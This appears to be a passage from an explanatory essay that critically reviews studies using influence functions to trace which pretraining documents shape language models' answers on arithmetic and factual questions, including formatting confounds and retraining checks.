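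The influence scores cannot easily separate the plan from the arithmetic because they cover the whole response, and much of each response is fixed wording such as "Substituting the values into the formula". Ruis and colleagues observe that the particular numbers hardly seem to affect the correlations. They suggest that the attention layers, which move information between tokens, may determine those numbers, but their calculation treats attention as fixed. The study is therefore better evidence that the models learned how to set out a solution than that they learned to subtract or multiply.

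Retraining experiments offer some support for the idea that models can learn general skills from text that contains no answers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trained models on text generated by simple algorithms, such as sequences of balanced brackets, and their accuracy at finding an item in a long prompt rose from 10% to 98%. But bracket sequences are very different from web pages about slopes, and finding an item in a prompt is a different task from arithmetic.

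The sample may have missed the documents that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this possibility but argue that the influential documents are clearly relevant, that the correlations hold for the reasoning questions but mostly not for the controls, and that the sample does contain many of the answers. They found steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. They also think it unlikely that a model would rely on rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

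The reply is reasonable for arithmetic but weaker for the other tasks, where the researchers found answers to only three steps outside the top 500. Their wider search also makes the contrast with facts less sharp. For the 7B model, nine of the 43 documents they found containing the answer to a mathematical step ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 for facts. For the 35B model, the figures were four of seven for mathematical steps and 15 of 17 for facts.

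A document that contains a step of a calculation may rank highly for another reason. A worksheet on the order of operations includes 5 − 3 = 2 and ranked second for the question (5 − 3) × 12, but it was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Most of those presumably did not involve 5 − 3, so the worksheet probably mattered because it shows the method.

Commonly stated answers are a bigger problem than missing ones. Like counterfactual memorisation, influence scores measure the effect of one document at a time, so each of the many documents containing 7 − 4 = 3 would probably have a low score whether the model recalls the answer or calculates it.

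Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that formatting drives part of the correlation between questions. Two slope questions whose responses had the same wording and layout had a correlation of 0.89. Two others had the same answer, −22, but one response had fewer line breaks, and their correlation was only 0.55. Even two unrelated factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the larva of a housefly, reached 0.63, apparently because both responses were short and put the answer in quotation marks.

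They argue that formatting can't be the whole explanation, since the most similarly formatted control questions reached a correlation of only 0.38, and two controls with quite different responses reached 0.35. However, the controls don't have the same layout as a full worked solution. A better control would keep the headings and line breaks of the slope responses but replace the calculation with something unrelated. High correlations between slope questions and these controls would suggest that formatting contributes to the effect.

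The documents' influence scores also differed between the two models, with an average correlation of 0.02 for questions given to both. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model relies on different and more abstractly related data, as Grosse and colleagues found. Noise in the estimates could produce the same result. Repeating the calculation with two models that differ only in their random starting point would help distinguish these explanations.

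### Comparing influence with retraining

Ruis and colleagues checked their estimates by removing influential examples and retraining, but only in fine-tuning. In one test, they fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions that often involve arithmetic. Removing 2,000 examples at random left it with 57% accuracy. Accuracy was 38% when they instead removed the 2,000 with the highest influence scores, and 43% when they chose the 2,000 by gradient similarity. A test with multiple-choice questions gave smaller differences in the same direction. Influence scores can therefore find examples that matter for accuracy, but these results do not show that the scores work for pretraining, where each document is a tiny part of a much larger corpus. They did not run that test because of its cost.

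*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that several recent studies found only a weak correspondence between influence estimates and the effects of deleting or reweighting data in language models. The most relevant test comes from Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, who removed known material from pretraining data and checked whether influence functions could find it:

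1. Choose a grammatical pattern or fact, and remove every training sentence that contains it.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on what remains.
3. Keep the test items that only the model trained on the full text gets right, since these depend on the removed sentences.
4. Rank training sentences by their estimated influence on those items, and count how many of the top ten are among the removed ones.

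In the full-text models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the success of tracing depended heavily on the material. For quantifiers after "there", where a model should prefer "There are few cars" to "There are all cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", only 30% did, though many of the others were related, such as "The boy hurt his knee". For facts, the best figures were 35% on general text and 26% on Wikipedia.

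In the Wikipedia results, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences with one entity may really help, as Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments suggest, but some of the high rankings are probably artefacts. About a fifth of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high rankings to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

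Facts were also difficult to isolate. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from about 20% by only 3.7 percentage points on general text and 3.2 on Wikipedia, so most facts the models knew did not clearly depend on those sentences. The models were small, and the researchers trained each version only once, although influence estimates vary with the randomness of training. The results still weaken any argument that depends on an answer's absence from the top-ranked documents. They weaken Ruis and colleagues' comparison between facts and mathematics less, since errors in the method should affect both, though not necessarily equally.

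### Frequent terms whose documents have no effect

A count treats every occurrence of a term alike. If 24 appears in a million recipes and ten thousand multiplication exercises, its frequency comes mostly from the recipes, which may contribute nothing to the answer to 24 × 18. An influence estimate can separate the effect of the recipes from that of the exercises. If it shows that the documents that make a term frequent had no effect on the answer, the term's frequency is unlikely to explain the model's success through recall.

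Ruis and colleagues found an answer that was in the training data but apparently unimportant. For one arithmetic question, two documents in the sample together contained both steps of the solution. They ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of five million, so neither appears to have helped much, and the lower one may have made the response less likely. A search for the steps would have found both documents and suggested that the model had recalled the answer.

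A model may still be recalling a common equation even if two documents containing it rank low in influence, because other documents could supply the same steps. A researcher would need to add up the estimated influence of all documents that contain the equation. This sum is approximate, since removing many documents at once can have effects that the separate estimates miss. A small sum would be more convincing if retraining without all these documents also left the answer unchanged.

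Researchers could apply the same approach to the performance gap in arithmetic. If a model recalls the answer to 24 × 18, documents with 24 near 432 should influence that answer but have little influence on its answer to 23 × 18. If it multiplies, many of the same worked examples should influence both answers. Ruis and colleagues did not compare common numbers with rare ones, and they chose tasks the models could already do. The Pythia models would suit this experiment because their training data is public and their multiplication gap is large.
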